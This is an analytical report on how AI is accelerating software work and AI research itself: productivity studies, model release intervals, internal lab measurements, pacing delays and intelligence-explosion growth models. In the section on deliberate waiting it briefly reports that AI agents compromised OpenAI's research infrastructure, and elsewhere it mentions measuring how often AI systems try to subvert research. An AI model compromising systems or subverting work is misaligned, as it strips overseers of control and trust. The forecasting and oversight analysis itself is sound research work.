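He and colleagues consider this company close to a best case, because it paid for unlimited AI use and had many new projects. The gain from adopting AI was 44% in projects that began in 2022 or later but only 12% in older ones, and the 12% could have been due to chance. Monthly spending per developer on one AI tool alone rose from $42 in July 2025 to $856 in April 2026, so the cost of AI per pull request rose more than tenfold.

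### From code to releases

Demirer, Musolff and Yang (2026), in *Writing Code vs. Shipping Code*, traced what happens to the extra code, using data on more than 100,000 developers on GitHub, a site where programmers store and share their work. They compared developers who adopted AI tools with similar ones a year earlier. They found that adopters made 180% more *commits*, the sets of changes that programmers save as they work, but only 30% more releases.

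| Measure | Autocomplete | Agents that work alongside a programmer | Agents that work alone | All three added together |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Lines of code | +228% | +741% | +658% | 17.3 times |
| Commits | +36% | +109% | +34% | 2.8 times |
| Pull requests | +11% | +65% | +72% | 2.5 times |
| Projects worked on | +14% | +26% | +14% | 1.5 times |
| Releases | +10% | +20% | Not estimated | 1.3 times |

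The last column adds up effects from different groups of developers, so no single group increased its commits by 180%. The figure for releases may also be too low, because it includes no effect from agents that work alone. These agents can't publish releases themselves, but some of their code must end up in releases that people publish.

Demirer and colleagues explain the shrinking gains with a model in which every stage combines the output of the previous stage with human work. More code is of little use if nobody has more time to review it. With the values that best fit the data on autocomplete, a gain of *g* at one stage leads to this gain at the next:

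*next gain = 1 ÷ cube root of (0.75 ÷ g³ + 0.25)*

Autocomplete multiplied lines of code by 3.3. Applying the formula five times gives multipliers of 1.55 for files changed (the measured value was 1.51), 1.30 for commits (1.36), 1.19 for pull requests (1.11), 1.13 for projects (1.14) and 1.09 for releases (1.10). The formula fits well, but two of the values in it were chosen to match the measurements.

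By the same formula, even an unlimited supply of code would increase releases by only about 9%, almost the same increase as from autocomplete. Tools that only write code faster can therefore add little more to releases. Agents that work alongside a programmer increased releases by 20%, presumably because they also help with later stages such as preparing pull requests. If AI takes over more of the reviewing and testing, the formula's values will change and more of the extra code could reach users.

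Evidence from inside companies points to the same bottleneck. *Artificial Intelligence in the Firm* (Chen and Stratton, 2026) used records from about 700 firms up to March 2026. After firms adopted AI agents, their programmers wrote 30% more lines of code and submitted 23% more pull requests. The number of tasks that firms completed and put into use did not rise significantly, and the data rule out an increase of more than 12%. Reviews took longer and more often led to revisions. At He and colleagues' company, AI-written changes did not need more rounds of review, so the extra revisions may depend on how a firm uses the tools.

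AI-written code can also pass every automated test and still be unacceptable to the people who maintain a project. According to METR's *Notes*, in March 2026 maintainers would have rejected roughly half of the test-passing changes that recent AI agents wrote for a standard set of coding problems. The amount of code merged is therefore a poor measure of progress, and this applies to Anthropic's report that its staff merge eight times as much code a day as before AI. *93% of Developers Use AI Coding Tools. Productivity Hasn't Moved* notes that DORA's surveys link AI adoption to more frequent delivery but also to greater instability, which suggests that some faults reach users as well.

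Researchers disagree about whether the gains from AI grow over time mainly because models improve or because developers get more practice. Demirer and colleagues mainly credit better models, because early users of Claude Code, Anthropic's coding agent, became much more productive when a new model arrived in November 2025. In a study by He and colleagues, developers gained more as they used AI more, but the gap between AI users and non-users didn't widen after new models came out. That test was weak, since few developers still worked without AI by then. If better models are the main cause, companies can expect further gains with each release, whereas gains from practice should level off once everyone is experienced.

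### From releases to use

Some of the extra work is also less valuable. METR (2026) asked 349 technical workers about their use of AI between February and April. The median participant reported working three times as fast with AI but producing only 1.4 to 2 times as much value, depending on how METR worded the question. METR gives the example of a researcher who uses AI to build an interactive data dashboard. The speed-up is large, since building it by hand would have taken much longer, but the researcher wouldn't have built it without AI because it isn't important to the project. Even the lower figures may be too high, given how far developers in METR's first trial overestimated their own speed.

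Demirer and colleagues found that the number of new iPhone apps rose from between 30,000 and 50,000 a month in early 2025 to about 100,000 in April 2026. New Chrome extensions rose from about 5,000 a month in 2023 to 13,000. But the total use of each month's new apps or extensions during their first three months did not rise in Apple's store, the Chrome store or Google's store for Android apps.

A larger share of the new apps also found almost no users. On the iPhone, the share with fewer than ten ratings after three months rose from about 79% to 86%. But if the number of new apps doubled while the share with at least ten ratings fell from 21% to 14%, the number with at least ten ratings still rose by a third. Demirer and colleagues therefore go too far when they conclude that the additional apps did not help people find software that suited them better.

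Total use is also hard to increase, because people have only so many hours a day to spend on their phones, and an excellent new app may just take time from an older one. Three months may be too short for people to discover a new app, especially with twice as many competitors in the search results. And app stores don't include the software that companies write for their own use, which can be valuable with only ten users.

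## How fast AI companies now develop new models

Until mid-2025, OpenAI and Anthropic each released a major model about every five or six months. Since then, the interval has been closer to three months. As with phones and chips, though, release dates alone can't show how long a model takes to develop or how much better it is than the last one.

### From the first experiment to release

Work on a new model starts with ideas for improving the last one, such as cleaner training data or a change to the network's design. Researchers try each idea on small models, which they can train in hours or days, and extrapolate from the results to estimate whether it would help a large one. Chan and colleagues write that researchers can already extrapolate from very small models in some cases, but may learn little from small experiments about what works at the largest scale.

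The ideas that survive go into the training run, which takes three months or more. The resulting model contains a great deal of knowledge but does not yet follow instructions well. In post-training, developers train it on examples of good answers and give it tasks whose results a computer can check, then adjust it to do more of what worked. They test what the finished model can do, including whether it could help with a cyberattack. Employees usually start using it before the public can.

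AI agents can help at every stage, but they can't make chips compute faster. Companies can avoid some training runs by post-training the same model repeatedly, or shorten runs by finding methods that reach a given ability with less computation. Chan and colleagues say it is unclear how far these approaches can go.

AI companies now seem to release models sooner after the training run. OpenAI finished training GPT-4 in August 2022 and released it in March 2023, seven months later. Anthropic's staff were already using Claude Mythos Preview in March 2026, and selected customers got it in April. OpenAI released GPT-6 Astra in September 2026, and the programmer Simon Willison (2026) guesses from a jump in its researchers' spending on AI agents that they got the model in late July. These cases aren't quite comparable, since GPT-4's seven months include all of its post-training. But a new model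 now apparently starts speeding up its developer's research only a month or two before customers can use it.

### Release dates since 2023

The table lists the release months of the two companies' main models, based on the companies' announcements. It leaves out cheaper versions and many updates, such as GPT-4.1 and Claude Opus 4.1.

| OpenAI model | Released | Months since last | Anthropic model | Released | Months since last |
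|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4 | March 2023 | – | Claude | March 2023 | – |
| GPT-4 Turbo | November 2023 | 8 | Claude 2 | July 2023 | 4 |
| GPT-4o | May 2024 | 6 | Claude 3 Opus | March 2024 | 8 |
| o1-preview | September 2024 | 4 | Claude 3.5 Sonnet | June 2024 | 3 |
| o3 | April 2025 | 7 | Claude 3.7 Sonnet | February 2025 | 8 |
| GPT-5 | August 2025 | 4 | Claude Opus 4 | May 2025 | 3 |
| GPT-5.2 | December 2025 | 4 | Claude Opus 4.5 | November 2025 | 6 |
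| GPT-5.4 | March 2026 | 3 | Claude Opus 4.6 | February 2026 | 3 |
| GPT-5.6 | July 2026 | 4 | Claude Mythos Preview (selected customers) | April 2026 | 2 |
| GPT-6 Astra | September 2026 | 2 | Claude Fable 5 | June 2026 | 2 |
| GPT-6.2 Astra | November 2026 | 2 | Claude Fable 5.2 | November 2026 | 5 |

OpenAI's interval between model releases averaged 5.8 months up to GPT-5 and 3 months after it. Anthropic's averaged 5.2 months up to Claude Opus 4 and 3.6 months after it. These averages depend on which models are counted, and including every update would make the intervals much shorter.

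Whole version numbers are a poor measure of development speed because companies choose them partly for marketing. OpenAI took 29 months to get from GPT-4 to GPT-5 and 13 to get from GPT-5 to GPT-6, so by this measure it appears to have become more than twice as fast. Anthropic appears to have barely sped up, taking 14 months to get from Claude 3 Opus to Claude Opus 4 and 13 from there to Claude Fable 5.

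The time a company takes to develop a model is harder to find than the time between its releases. Several releases can come from one training run followed by different rounds of post-training, and companies rarely disclose which releases share a run. A company could therefore double its releases without starting more training runs or finishing any of them sooner.

### Progress on the Epoch Capabilities Index

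The frequency of releases doesn't show how much each new model improves, so progress has to be measured separately. The Epoch Capabilities Index, from Epoch AI, combines results from dozens of benchmarks (standard tests for AI models) into one score. Epoch jointly estimates how capable each model is and how hard each benchmark is, so it can compare models that were never tested on the same benchmarks. It set the scale by assigning 130 points to Claude 3.5 Sonnet and 150 to GPT-5.

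Points on the index add rather than multiply, so they need no logarithm. The rate of progress is simply points per year:

| Model | Released | Score | Gain over the row above | Points per year |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Claude 3.5 Sonnet | June 2024 | 130 | – | – |
| GPT-5 | August 2025 | 150 | 20 | 17 |
| Gemini 3 Pro (Google) | November 2025 | 154 | 4 | 16 |
| GPT-6 Astra | September 2026 | 169 | 15 | 18 |
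| Claude Fable 5.2 | November 2026 | 174 | 5 | 30 |

Epoch estimated in September 2026 that the best score had risen by about 14 points a year since September 2024. At that rate, a leading company would gain about seven points per release if it released a model every six months, and about three and a half if it released one every three months. Doubling the number of releases would then only divide the same progress into smaller steps.

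Progress has probably sped up as well, but by less than OpenAI's releases, which became almost twice as frequent. Between GPT-5 and Claude Fable 5.2, the best score rose by 24 points in 15 months, or 19 a year, which is 1.4 times the trend. The last gain in the table, five points in two months, looks much faster still, but it could easily be partly luck because Epoch puts Gemini 3 Pro's score anywhere from 151.5 to 158.4.

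An earlier acceleration in AI progress had little to do with AI doing research. Epoch AI's *AI capabilities progress has sped up* dates a 90% increase in the rate of progress to April 2024, around the time companies began to focus on reinforcement learning and "reasoning" models, which work through a problem at length before answering. At Anthropic, AI wrote less than a tenth of the code until early 2025. The pace of progress can therefore nearly double because people find a better method, so a second doubling would not by itself show that AI caused it.

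### METR's time horizons

METR, the nonprofit that ran the trials with software developers, tracks the length of tasks that AI can complete. It times skilled people on a set of tasks, then has models attempt them. A model's *time horizon* is how long people take to do tasks that the model completes with a 50% success rate. A model with a 12-hour horizon may need only one hour for a task that takes people 12 hours.

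Anthropic's *When AI builds itself* (June 2026) reports that the horizon is now doubling about every four months instead of every seven. Claude 3 Opus had a horizon of about four minutes in March 2024, Claude 3.7 Sonnet reached an hour and a half a year later, and Claude Opus 4.6 reached 12 hours a year after that. Growth across these three models slowed, however, from 4.5 doublings in the first year to three in the second.

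METR could say only that Claude Mythos Preview had a horizon of at least 16 hours, near the limit of what METR's tasks can measure. The tasks also have clear goals, and success half the time is not enough for work that nobody checks. A longer horizon can still shorten a research cycle, because a researcher has to keep returning to a model that can handle only ten-minute tasks, but can leave one that can handle a day's work to run an experiment overnight.

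### Measurements from inside Anthropic

Benchmarks can't reveal how much AI speeds up the work of the companies that build it. Anthropic has published several measurements of this:

| Measure | Comparison | With newer AI |
|---|---|---|
| Share of merged code that Claude wrote | Low single digits, early 2025 | Over 80%, May 2026 |
| Code merged per engineer per day | 2024 | 8 times as much, spring 2026 |
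| Staff's own estimate of their output | Working without AI | 4 times as much, March 2026 |
| Speed-up of a small training program | 3 times, May 2025 | 52 times, April 2026 |
| Share of a research gap closed | 23%, by two people | 97%, by AI agents |
| Work that AI completed with only high-level supervision | 1%, March 2026 | 26%, August 2026 |

Anthropic calls the eightfold increase in code "almost certainly an overstatement" of the productivity gain. The 80% figure may be slightly too low, because some of the remaining lines come from automatic tools rather than people. Neither figure measures whether the code was useful.

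The fourfold estimate is the median answer from 130 members of Anthropic's research teams. The company asked how much they produced with Claude Mythos Preview compared with working without AI, and told them to consider only projects they would have worked on anyway. Anthropic expects the true figure was somewhat lower.

The 52-fold speed-up comes from a test that Anthropic gives each new model. The model is given a program that trains a small AI model and must make it run as fast as possible while still passing a set of checks. A skilled person needs four to eight hours to make the program four times as fast. The result depends heavily on how inefficient the original program was, and Anthropic warns against reading it as a speed-up of real training. Experts have already spent years working on a company's main training code, so it has much less waste to remove.

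The research gap comes from an AI safety problem, which is whether a weak model can supervise a stronger one. The gap is the difference in performance between the weak supervisor and the strong model trained on correct answers. Two researchers closed 23% of it in about a week. A team of AI agents closed 97%, using 800 combined hours of work and about $18,000 of computing.

If the two researchers worked 40 hours each, the agents had ten times as much working time, but they used it quickly by running in parallel. People had chosen the problem and written the scoring method, which is often the hardest part of research. The agents' solution did not transfer cleanly to the large models that Anthropic sells. Even so, the agents thought of and ran every experiment themselves, which no system could have done two years earlier.

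Anthropic also tested whether Claude can choose what to do next. It found 129 moments when a researcher had taken an unhelpful path, showed a model only what had happened up to then, and asked for the next step. Another copy of Claude, which could see how the session ended, judged whose choice was better. Claude Opus 4.5 beat the researcher 51% of the time, and Claude Mythos Preview did so 64% of the time. But in 127 other moments, when the researcher had made a good choice, the models did better only about 20% of the time. The results are decent evidence that Claude can catch its users' mistakes, but no evidence that its judgement is better than theirs.

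The newest figure, the rise from 1% to 26%, is the most relevant to cycle times because work that needs little supervision doesn't have to wait for a person. Chan and colleagues report it from Anthropic's *Measurements for understanding the pace of AI development inside frontier labs*. By Amdahl's law, if that 26% took no time and nothing else changed, Anthropic's research would become 1.35 times as fast. The real effect could be larger, since AI also speeds up much of the supervised work, or smaller, if the unsupervised work wasn't what delayed projects.

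### Measurements from inside OpenAI

OpenAI's *Research acceleration* (2026) reports that by mid-August the company's research staff used 3.1 agent-workdays for every human workday. An agent-workday is eight hours of an AI agent running. Before June, there were still fewer agent-workdays than human workdays. The median researcher used more than $600 worth of AI a day, at the prices OpenAI charges customers, and the heaviest tenth of users more than $7,000.

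An agent that runs for eight hours may do less than a day's work, because it can spend most of that time waiting for a computation or pursuing a mistake. More than half of the four- to eight-hour tasks that agents completed successfully needed a person to step in at least once. High-level planning made up very little of the agents' output.

Each researcher also ran more experiments, reaching a record in August, but OpenAI's computing power had also grown significantly. OpenAI expects overall progress to lag behind all these measures because the work AI can't do will take up more of its researchers' time.

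The most telling evidence of faster development at OpenAI may be a drop in requests for help. Several teams held office hours for colleagues whose experiments had broken down. Attendance fell during 2026, and one team stopped holding the sessions. Questions in a main internal help channel also declined, apparently without moving elsewhere. If an agent can fix an experiment immediately, researchers don't have to wait for an expert, which shortens the development cycle. OpenAI did not measure how many days this saves.

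### Why the internal figures run high

Companies can measure AI's speed most easily on tasks with a clear score, which are also the tasks AI does best. The 52-fold speed-up and the 97% figure both come from such tasks. Deciding whether a surprising result is real or caused by a bug has no score, so the averages don't include it.

Counting code has a different flaw, because the count includes code for work that nobody would have done by hand, like the data dashboard in METR's example. In April 2026, Claude made more than 800 fixes at Anthropic that cut one class of errors by a factor of 1,000. The engineer in charge estimated that a person would have needed four years to do this. Nobody would have spent that long on it, so Anthropic gained more reliable software but did not save four years of an engineer's time.

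In an earlier survey by Anthropic, staff said they used Claude in 60% of their work and were 50% more productive, and that 27% of the work Claude helped with would otherwise not have happened. Those extra tasks would then make up about 16% of everything they did. If the extra tasks were worth nothing, the productivity gain would be 26% instead of 50%. They were surely worth something, since they included tools and exploratory work, so the true gain lies between 26% and 50%.

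People are also bad at judging their own speed, as the developers in METR's first trial were. METR's *Updated Review of "Risks from automated R&D" section* criticises another Anthropic survey for its sample size and for the coarseness and framing of its questions, and concludes that the answers were little evidence about the overall level of risk. Employees of an AI company may be especially inclined to think well of its product.

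### From uplift to faster progress

Even if AI made Anthropic's staff four times as productive, as they say it does, the company's models would not improve four times as fast. Experiments and training runs would still take time, and some of the extra work would duplicate colleagues' work.

Estimates differ on how much productivity uplift a company needs to double its rate of progress. Anthropic estimated that it would need "roughly an order of magnitude" more than it had observed. In *If Mythos actually made Anthropic employees 4x more productive*, the AI safety organisation Redwood Research interprets this as an uplift of about 40 times and guesses that about five times would be enough. If the rate of progress is proportional to uplift raised to a constant power, a fourfold uplift would make progress 1.8 times as fast on Redwood's guess and 1.3 times as fast on Anthropic's estimate.

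METR, an outside group, spent more than eleven weeks investigating the pace of AI development at Anthropic. It examined the company's data on benchmarks, computing, staff numbers and AI use, and interviewed about 15 employees. In *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026), METR concluded that Anthropic was probably improving its models on well-specified tasks about twice as fast as it had between March 2024 and October 2025.

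The estimate rests mainly on Anthropic's own version of the Epoch index. Bot Mutiny's *METR Estimates Anthropic Is Improving Its Models About Twice as Fast* (2026) reports that scores had grown 1.9 times as fast since October 2025 as before, with a plausible range of 1.5 to 2.8. Other reasonable ways of analysing the data gave figures between 1.1 and 2.9. When METR included other companies' models, the figure fell to 1.4, the same as the rough calculation from Epoch's public scores. METR suggests the gap may exist because Anthropic's earlier scores were too low, which would make its later growth look faster, or because other companies tune their models more closely to benchmarks.

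*Over eight months of progress in two*, an analysis of Claude Mythos Preview's jump on the index, raises the possibility that Anthropic also got a one-off boost from building a bigger model. If so, progress should slow again, though perhaps not to its old pace, according to the analysis. However, Lorica (2026) reports in *AI Is Speeding Up the Teams Building AI* that METR is confident faster growth in training computation does not explain the acceleration.

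METR tentatively guesses that AI accounts for about 80% of the current acceleration, although other causes probably mattered more in late 2025. If the rate of progress doubled and AI caused 80% of the increase, other causes alone would have made progress 1.2 times as fast. AI would then have made it about 1.7 times as fast as it would otherwise have been. That is more than Anthropic's rule predicts for a fourfold uplift, so either the uplift had grown substantially since the March survey or Anthropic underestimated how much uplift speeds up progress.

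In a public document in August, Anthropic said that AI was speeding up its research significantly, "but not yet by a factor of 2". Brinsa (2026), in *Twice as Fast, Mostly Redacted*, reports that a private version put the central estimate just below two and called it plausible that the true figure was higher. METR calculated a factor of 1.97 from one of the indicators in the document. In its *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026), METR agreed that the risk of catastrophe from Anthropic's July models was low, but thought the models might already have crossed the company's early warning threshold.

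The main weakness of METR's assessment is that outsiders can't check it. Anthropic removed most of the evidence METR found most informative, to avoid helping competitors. METR took no payment for the work and disclosed the removals, so there is no particular reason to distrust it. But a speed-up of between 1.4 and 2 times is a safer conclusion than a doubling, and the estimate applies to tasks with clear answers at one company.

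Chan, Padarath and colleagues (2026), in *Measuring AI R&D Automation*, propose more than a dozen measures that companies could track to show how far AI is automating their research. These include the number of researchers, how they spend their time, how companies divide their computing power, what share of research spending goes on computing rather than people, and how often AI systems try to subvert the work. Each measure can mislead on its own, so they propose reading them together. If a company's output doubled while the number of researchers and chips stayed constant, for instance, AI would be a much more likely cause than if all three doubled. Measuring the development cycle itself would also require companies to publish when they began and finished each stage of a model, which neither OpenAI nor Anthropic does routinely.

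### Waiting on purpose

Companies can also deliberately slow development. On July 20, 2026, after discovering that AI agents had compromised its research infrastructure, OpenAI shut down a service it used for training and later restored it with tight restrictions. It also paused reinforcement learning on its latest models for two weeks. On August 7, it restricted GPT-6 Astra further because the model might have critical hacking abilities. Over the next week, the computing power that researchers used on Astra-class models fell by 59%, but they made up for about 85% of the drop by shifting computing power to other models.

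In *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2*, Amodei (2026) announced on November 30 that Anthropic had delayed the training run for its next model by at least six weeks, from November to January. The company wanted time to improve the model's alignment (how reliably it behaves as intended) and the security of its *weights* (the numbers that make up the trained network, which a thief could copy). No incident prompted the delay. *Amodei Declares That Pretraining Is Paused For Six Weeks* (StanislavKrym, 2026) quotes Amodei calling six weeks "very substantial" because leading American companies are rarely more than a few months apart.

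After training each model that advances the frontier, Anthropic will also wait 14 days before using it for research on making future models more capable. Amodei describes this as an experiment and proposes that the law require a wait of 60 to 90 days. Anthropic's rule does not cover safety research, so staff can use a new model for that from the first day.

The AI Futures Project, a forecasting group, has a model of how AI progress might accelerate. Lifland (2026), in *Reacting to Dario’s “We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2”*, used it to estimate the effect of the delays, and Gould and Bostock (2026), in *A 60-day waiting period would delay ASI by only 126 days*, ran it separately to see how much later *superintelligence*, AI far beyond human ability, would arrive:

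| Delay | Lifland's median estimate | Gould and Bostock's estimate |
|---|---|---|
| One training run starts six weeks late | Dangerous capabilities arrive 2–3 days later | – |
| 14-day wait for every new model | Full automation of AI research arrives about 2 weeks later | Superintelligence arrives 37 days later |
| 60-day wait for every new model (60–90 days in Lifland's estimate) | Full automation of AI research arrives about 2 months later | Superintelligence arrives 126 days later |

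The six-week delay has so little effect because Anthropic's other research continues. Staff can keep improving the current model and testing ideas on small ones, so the training run that starts in January will include six more weeks of discoveries. Lifland thinks the model behind this estimate slightly understates the effect. One commenter on StanislavKrym's post interprets the essay as saying that Anthropic would also move capabilities researchers to safety work. If it does, the total slowdown could also be larger.

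A shorter wait can have a bigger effect if it applies to every model. In *Dario Amodei quantifies how much Anthropic is willing to pace the frontier*, the mathematician Häggström (2026) assumes for the sake of argument that six more generations of Claude separate the start of rapid self-improvement from a critical level of ability. Six waits of 14 days add up to 84 days, which he considers hopelessly inadequate. Gould and Bostock's figure of 37 days is less than half of that, because researchers use the previous model during each wait, and it is only slightly worse.

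All the figures in the table come from versions of the same model, so their rough agreement is weak evidence that they are right. They also depend on the assumption that the company follows the rule throughout. For the longer wait, Lifland also assumes that the rule applies to every small improvement. If it covered only major releases, a company could improve its models in steps too small to count as major releases and use each improved version for research the same day.

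## When each AI system speeds up work on the next

An AI model that helps build a better model also indirectly helps build the one after that. If each model speeds up work on the next enough, progress keeps getting faster instead of settling at a new pace. Chan and colleagues call this an *intelligence explosion* if it compresses advances that would otherwise take years into months or less. Whether one happens depends on how much each improvement speeds up research, how much harder the next improvement is to find, and how long an improvement takes to lead to better research.

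### Three loops and their delays

Forethought, a research organisation, describes three ways better AI can lead to still better AI. AI can improve its own software, which includes algorithms, training data and everything else apart from chips. It can design better chips. With robots, it can also build more chip factories.

| Loop | Main delay | Chance that progress accelerates through this loop alone | Room for improvement |
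|---|---|---|---|
| Software | About 3 months to train a new model | 50% | A trillion-fold |
| Chip technology | Many months to adapt factories and make the new chips | 65% | A million-fold |
| Chip production | Years to build new factories | 80% | 100,000-fold |

The probabilities apply once AI does all the work in a loop, and they don't account for regulation or conflict. The last column is in *effective compute*, which counts halving the computation a program needs as equal to doubling the number of chips. Forethought calls all these numbers very rough.

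The slowest loop, in which robots build factories and more robots, is the most likely to keep accelerating because it avoids the problem of duplicated discoveries.

The delay of "many months" for chip technology may be too short. It is about right for a new design on an existing process node, but TSMC takes five to seven years to develop a new node. AI would have to shorten node development too before most of the million-fold improvement became available.

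Forethought expects the software loop to start first because the work is entirely digital and AI companies already have detailed records of how their own staff do it. Most analyses therefore assume a fixed number of chips and examine whether better software alone could cause an intelligence explosion.

### When progress accelerates and when it fizzles

Forethought's *Will AI R&D Automation Cause a Software Intelligence Explosion?* (2025) explains the software loop with an example. A company has enough chips to run one AI researcher, which writes one paper a month. Two papers contain enough ideas to make the software twice as efficient, so after two months the same chips can run two AI researchers.

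The next doubling will be harder, and everything depends on how much harder. Here are two possibilities:

| Doubling | AI researchers | Papers needed if each doubling takes 3 times as many | Months | Papers needed if each takes 1.5 times as many | Months |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| First | 1 | 2 | 2 | 2 | 2 |
| Second | 2 | 6 | 3 | 3 | 1.5 |
| Third | 4 | 18 | 4.5 | 4.5 | 1.1 |
| Fourth | 8 | 54 | 6.8 | 6.8 | 0.8 |

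If the number of papers needed triples with each doubling while the number of researchers only doubles, progress gradually slows. If the number of papers needed rises by only half, each doubling takes 75% as long as the one before. Any number of doublings would then fit within eight months, so in theory the software would become infinitely good by the end of that time. In reality, physical limits would slow progress before then.

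The same reasoning works with the stepping-on-toes effect, λ, and the fishing-out effect, β. If *A* is the quality of AI software and *E* is the amount of research labour, then *A* improves at this rate:

*dA/dt = A^(1 − β) × E^λ*

While people do the research, *E* grows only as fast as companies can hire. Once AI does all of it, software that is twice as efficient lets the same chips run twice as many researchers, so *E* is proportional to *A*. Replacing *E* with *A*, and leaving out a constant, gives:

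*dA/dt = A^(1 + λ − β)*

Dividing by *A* gives the growth rate, which is *A* to the power λ − β. The growth rate rises as the software improves if λ is greater than β, that is, if the returns to research effort, *r* = λ ÷ β, are above 1. Each doubling then takes 2^(β − λ) times as long as the one before. In the example with papers, λ is 1, and *r* is 0.63 in the fizzle and 1.7 in the explosion.

Replacing *E* with *A* is reasonable if better software only makes AI researchers cheaper to run. It is harder to justify if the software makes them smarter, because nobody knows how many ordinary researchers a smarter one is worth. Chan and colleagues assume that the effective number of researchers rises in proportion, and call this "potentially questionable". The assumption could be too cautious, since even a huge number of mediocre researchers may not replace one genius.

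### Ten times as fast in 17 months

Chan and colleagues take their values from *The software intelligence explosion debate needs experiments* (2025), in which Ho and Whitfill estimated *r* for three areas of AI research. Across the three, λ averages 1.40 and β averages 1.01, so *r* is about 1.4. The first doubling takes 4.5 months, roughly the time better software now takes to double training efficiency. Each later doubling takes 76% as long as the one before.

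The software has to double about 8.5 times for progress to become ten times as fast. Chan and colleagues round this up to nine doublings, which take 17 months in total. A year of progress at today's pace would then take about five weeks. If the equation still held, the software would become infinitely good less than two months later.

The calculation is cautious in one way, because it starts from today's pace even though replacing a few thousand people with a vast number of AI researchers should speed up progress immediately. Chan and colleagues estimate that OpenAI's chips could run the equivalent of about 20 million researchers. They divide the ten trillion tokens (short pieces of text) that the chips can produce in a day by the 500,000 that a model uses for a day's research work. The true number could be ten times higher or lower, and the estimate assumes that expert AI researchers would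 need no more computing power than today's models.

However, a λ of 1.40 is hard to believe. It means that doubling the number of researchers would multiply their output by 2.6, as if people working at the same time never duplicated or delayed one another's work. The philosopher Ord (2026) points out in *The Dynamics of Intelligence Explosions* that the economist Charles Jones, who introduced the equation in 1995, allowed λ to be at most 1.

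Problems with the data may explain the high value of *r*. Ho and Whitfill measured research labour by counting published authors, which leaves out people in neighbouring fields whose work also helped. Computing power grew quickly over the same period, so some of the progress attributed to researchers may have come from having more chips. Chan and colleagues acknowledge both problems and say the second would make *r* look too high.

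Even if *r* is correct, a lower λ makes a large difference. To keep *r* the same, β has to fall in proportion:

| λ | β | Length of each doubling compared with the last | Doublings until progress is ten times as fast | Time needed |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1.40 | 1.01 | 76% | 9 | 17 months |
| 1 | 0.72 | 82% | 12 | 23 months |
| 0.75 | 0.54 | 87% | 16 | 2.5 years |
| 0.3 | 0.22 | 94% | 40 | 6 years |

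An *r* above 1 therefore means that progress will accelerate, but not necessarily quickly. In the last row, software would have to become a trillion times better before progress was ten times as fast. By Forethought's estimate, that would use up all the room for improvement.

### How good the estimates of r are

Nobody knows whether *r* is above 1. Ho and Whitfill's central estimates for the three areas run from 1.2 to 1.9, with 90% ranges of 0.7 to 2.1, 0.4 to 2.7 and 1.1 to 3.2. Two of these ranges include values below 1, so the data for those areas are compatible with a fizzle.

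Older estimates of *r* by Epoch AI, which Forethought collected, vary just as much. They are 0.8 for computer chess, 1.1 for linear programming (a standard method for planning and scheduling), 1.4 for image recognition, 1.6 for learning games from less data and 3.5 for programs that solve logic puzzles. Of these, image recognition is the closest to today's AI models and has the best data.

Forethought's *How quick and big would a software intelligence explosion be?* (2025) starts from the figure for image recognition and adjusts it five times:

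| Reason for the adjustment | *r* afterwards |
|---|---|
| Starting point | 1.4 |
| More efficient training also makes models more capable | 2.8 |
| Post-training improves models too | 4 |
| Computing power for experiments stops growing | 3 |
| Researchers no longer get bigger computers, which used to make new kinds of algorithm worthwhile | 1.7 |
| The easiest improvements are gone by the time AI does all the research | 1.2 |

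The adjustments are reasonable, but several are little more than guesses, and the result is sensitive to each of them. The first doubles *r*, a compromise between small machine-learning experiments, which suggest a factor of 1.7, and studies of human productivity, which suggest 2.5. Using 1.7 instead of 2 would lower the final figure to about 1.0, the threshold between acceleration and fizzling out. Forethought's own range for *r* is 0.4 to 3.6.

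A fizzle could still be fast at first. If the first doubling after full automation takes a month and *r* is 0.7, each doubling takes 35% longer than the last, but the software becomes about 30 times better in a little under a year. Forethought compares this with the yearly improvement in the best AI systems in early 2025, which came from more and better chips as well as better software.

### Why the length of each generation matters

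In 1985 the computer scientist Ray Solomonoff described a simple intelligence explosion. Suppose computers double in speed every two years, and AI takes over the research behind the doubling. After the first doubling, the AI researchers run twice as fast, so they need only one year for the next. The one after that takes six months. Since 2 + 1 + ½ + ¼ and so on adds up to 4, computers would become infinitely fast after four years.

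Suppose no doubling can take less than three months, because somebody has to make and install the new chips. The first four doublings take 24, 12, 6 and 3 months, or 45 months in total. From then on, computers double in speed every three months, a constant pace eight times the original. After four years, they are 32 times as fast as at the start instead of infinitely fast.

Ord generalizes this. In the equation for *A*, every improvement speeds up research immediately. In practice, an improvement helps only after a company has built it into a working system, a delay Ord calls the *generation time*. This differs from the time a technology takes to double, since one generation can bring more or less than a doubling.

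Once the delay is included, a *singularity*, in which *A* becomes infinite within a finite time, has two requirements:

- Generation times must shrink so quickly that infinitely many generations fit into a finite time.
- The gains from all those generations must add up to more than any limit.

Meeting one requirement by a wide margin does not make up for missing the other. If the generations last 1 year, ½, ⅓, ¼ and so on, the total time grows without limit, so there is no singularity even if each generation is a billion times better than the last. If they last 1 year, ½, ¼, ⅛ and so on, infinitely many fit into two years, and a singularity occurs even if each generation adds only one point to *A*.

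No one expects an infinite result in reality. Ord uses singularities mainly to find out what drives the fastest kinds of growth, and he finds that shorter generations matter more than bigger gains. He thinks it very unlikely that companies can shorten generations almost to zero.

This is a problem for the 17-month calculation, because its ninth doubling takes about two weeks, while a training run takes three months or more. Progress can still accelerate when the time between generations is fixed, because each generation can bring a bigger gain than the last. But if the AI researchers improve only once every three months, when a new model replaces the old one, progress would take a little over three years to become ten times as fast, instead of 17 months, with the same λ and β. By that point, each new model would have to be about 50 times as good as its predecessor.

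The generation time may be shorter than three months, because post-training and cheaper ways of running a model can speed up research within days or weeks. An AI agent can even rewrite its *scaffold*, the program that gives it tools and instructions, in seconds. But Ord expects scaffold improvements to run out quickly unless the model also improves. The effective generation time depends on how much each source contributes to total progress, which AI companies don't publish.

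Training runs could also get shorter. If a new method halves the computation needed to reach a given level of ability, a company can train an equally good model in half the time. But it gives up the better model it could have trained in the full three months. Forethought tested a version of its forecast in which companies use part of their software progress to shorten training runs, and the main results barely changed.

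Burtsev (2026), in *Recursive Criticality of AI Self-Improvement*, reaches a similar conclusion using a number like the one epidemiologists use for infections. The number is the boost an improvement gives to later research, divided by the rate at which research gets harder. If it is above 1, a small improvement leads to a larger one in the next cycle. If it is 1.5, the effect of a small improvement takes at least 1.7 cycles to double, or about five months with a three-month cycle, however many researchers and chips a company has.

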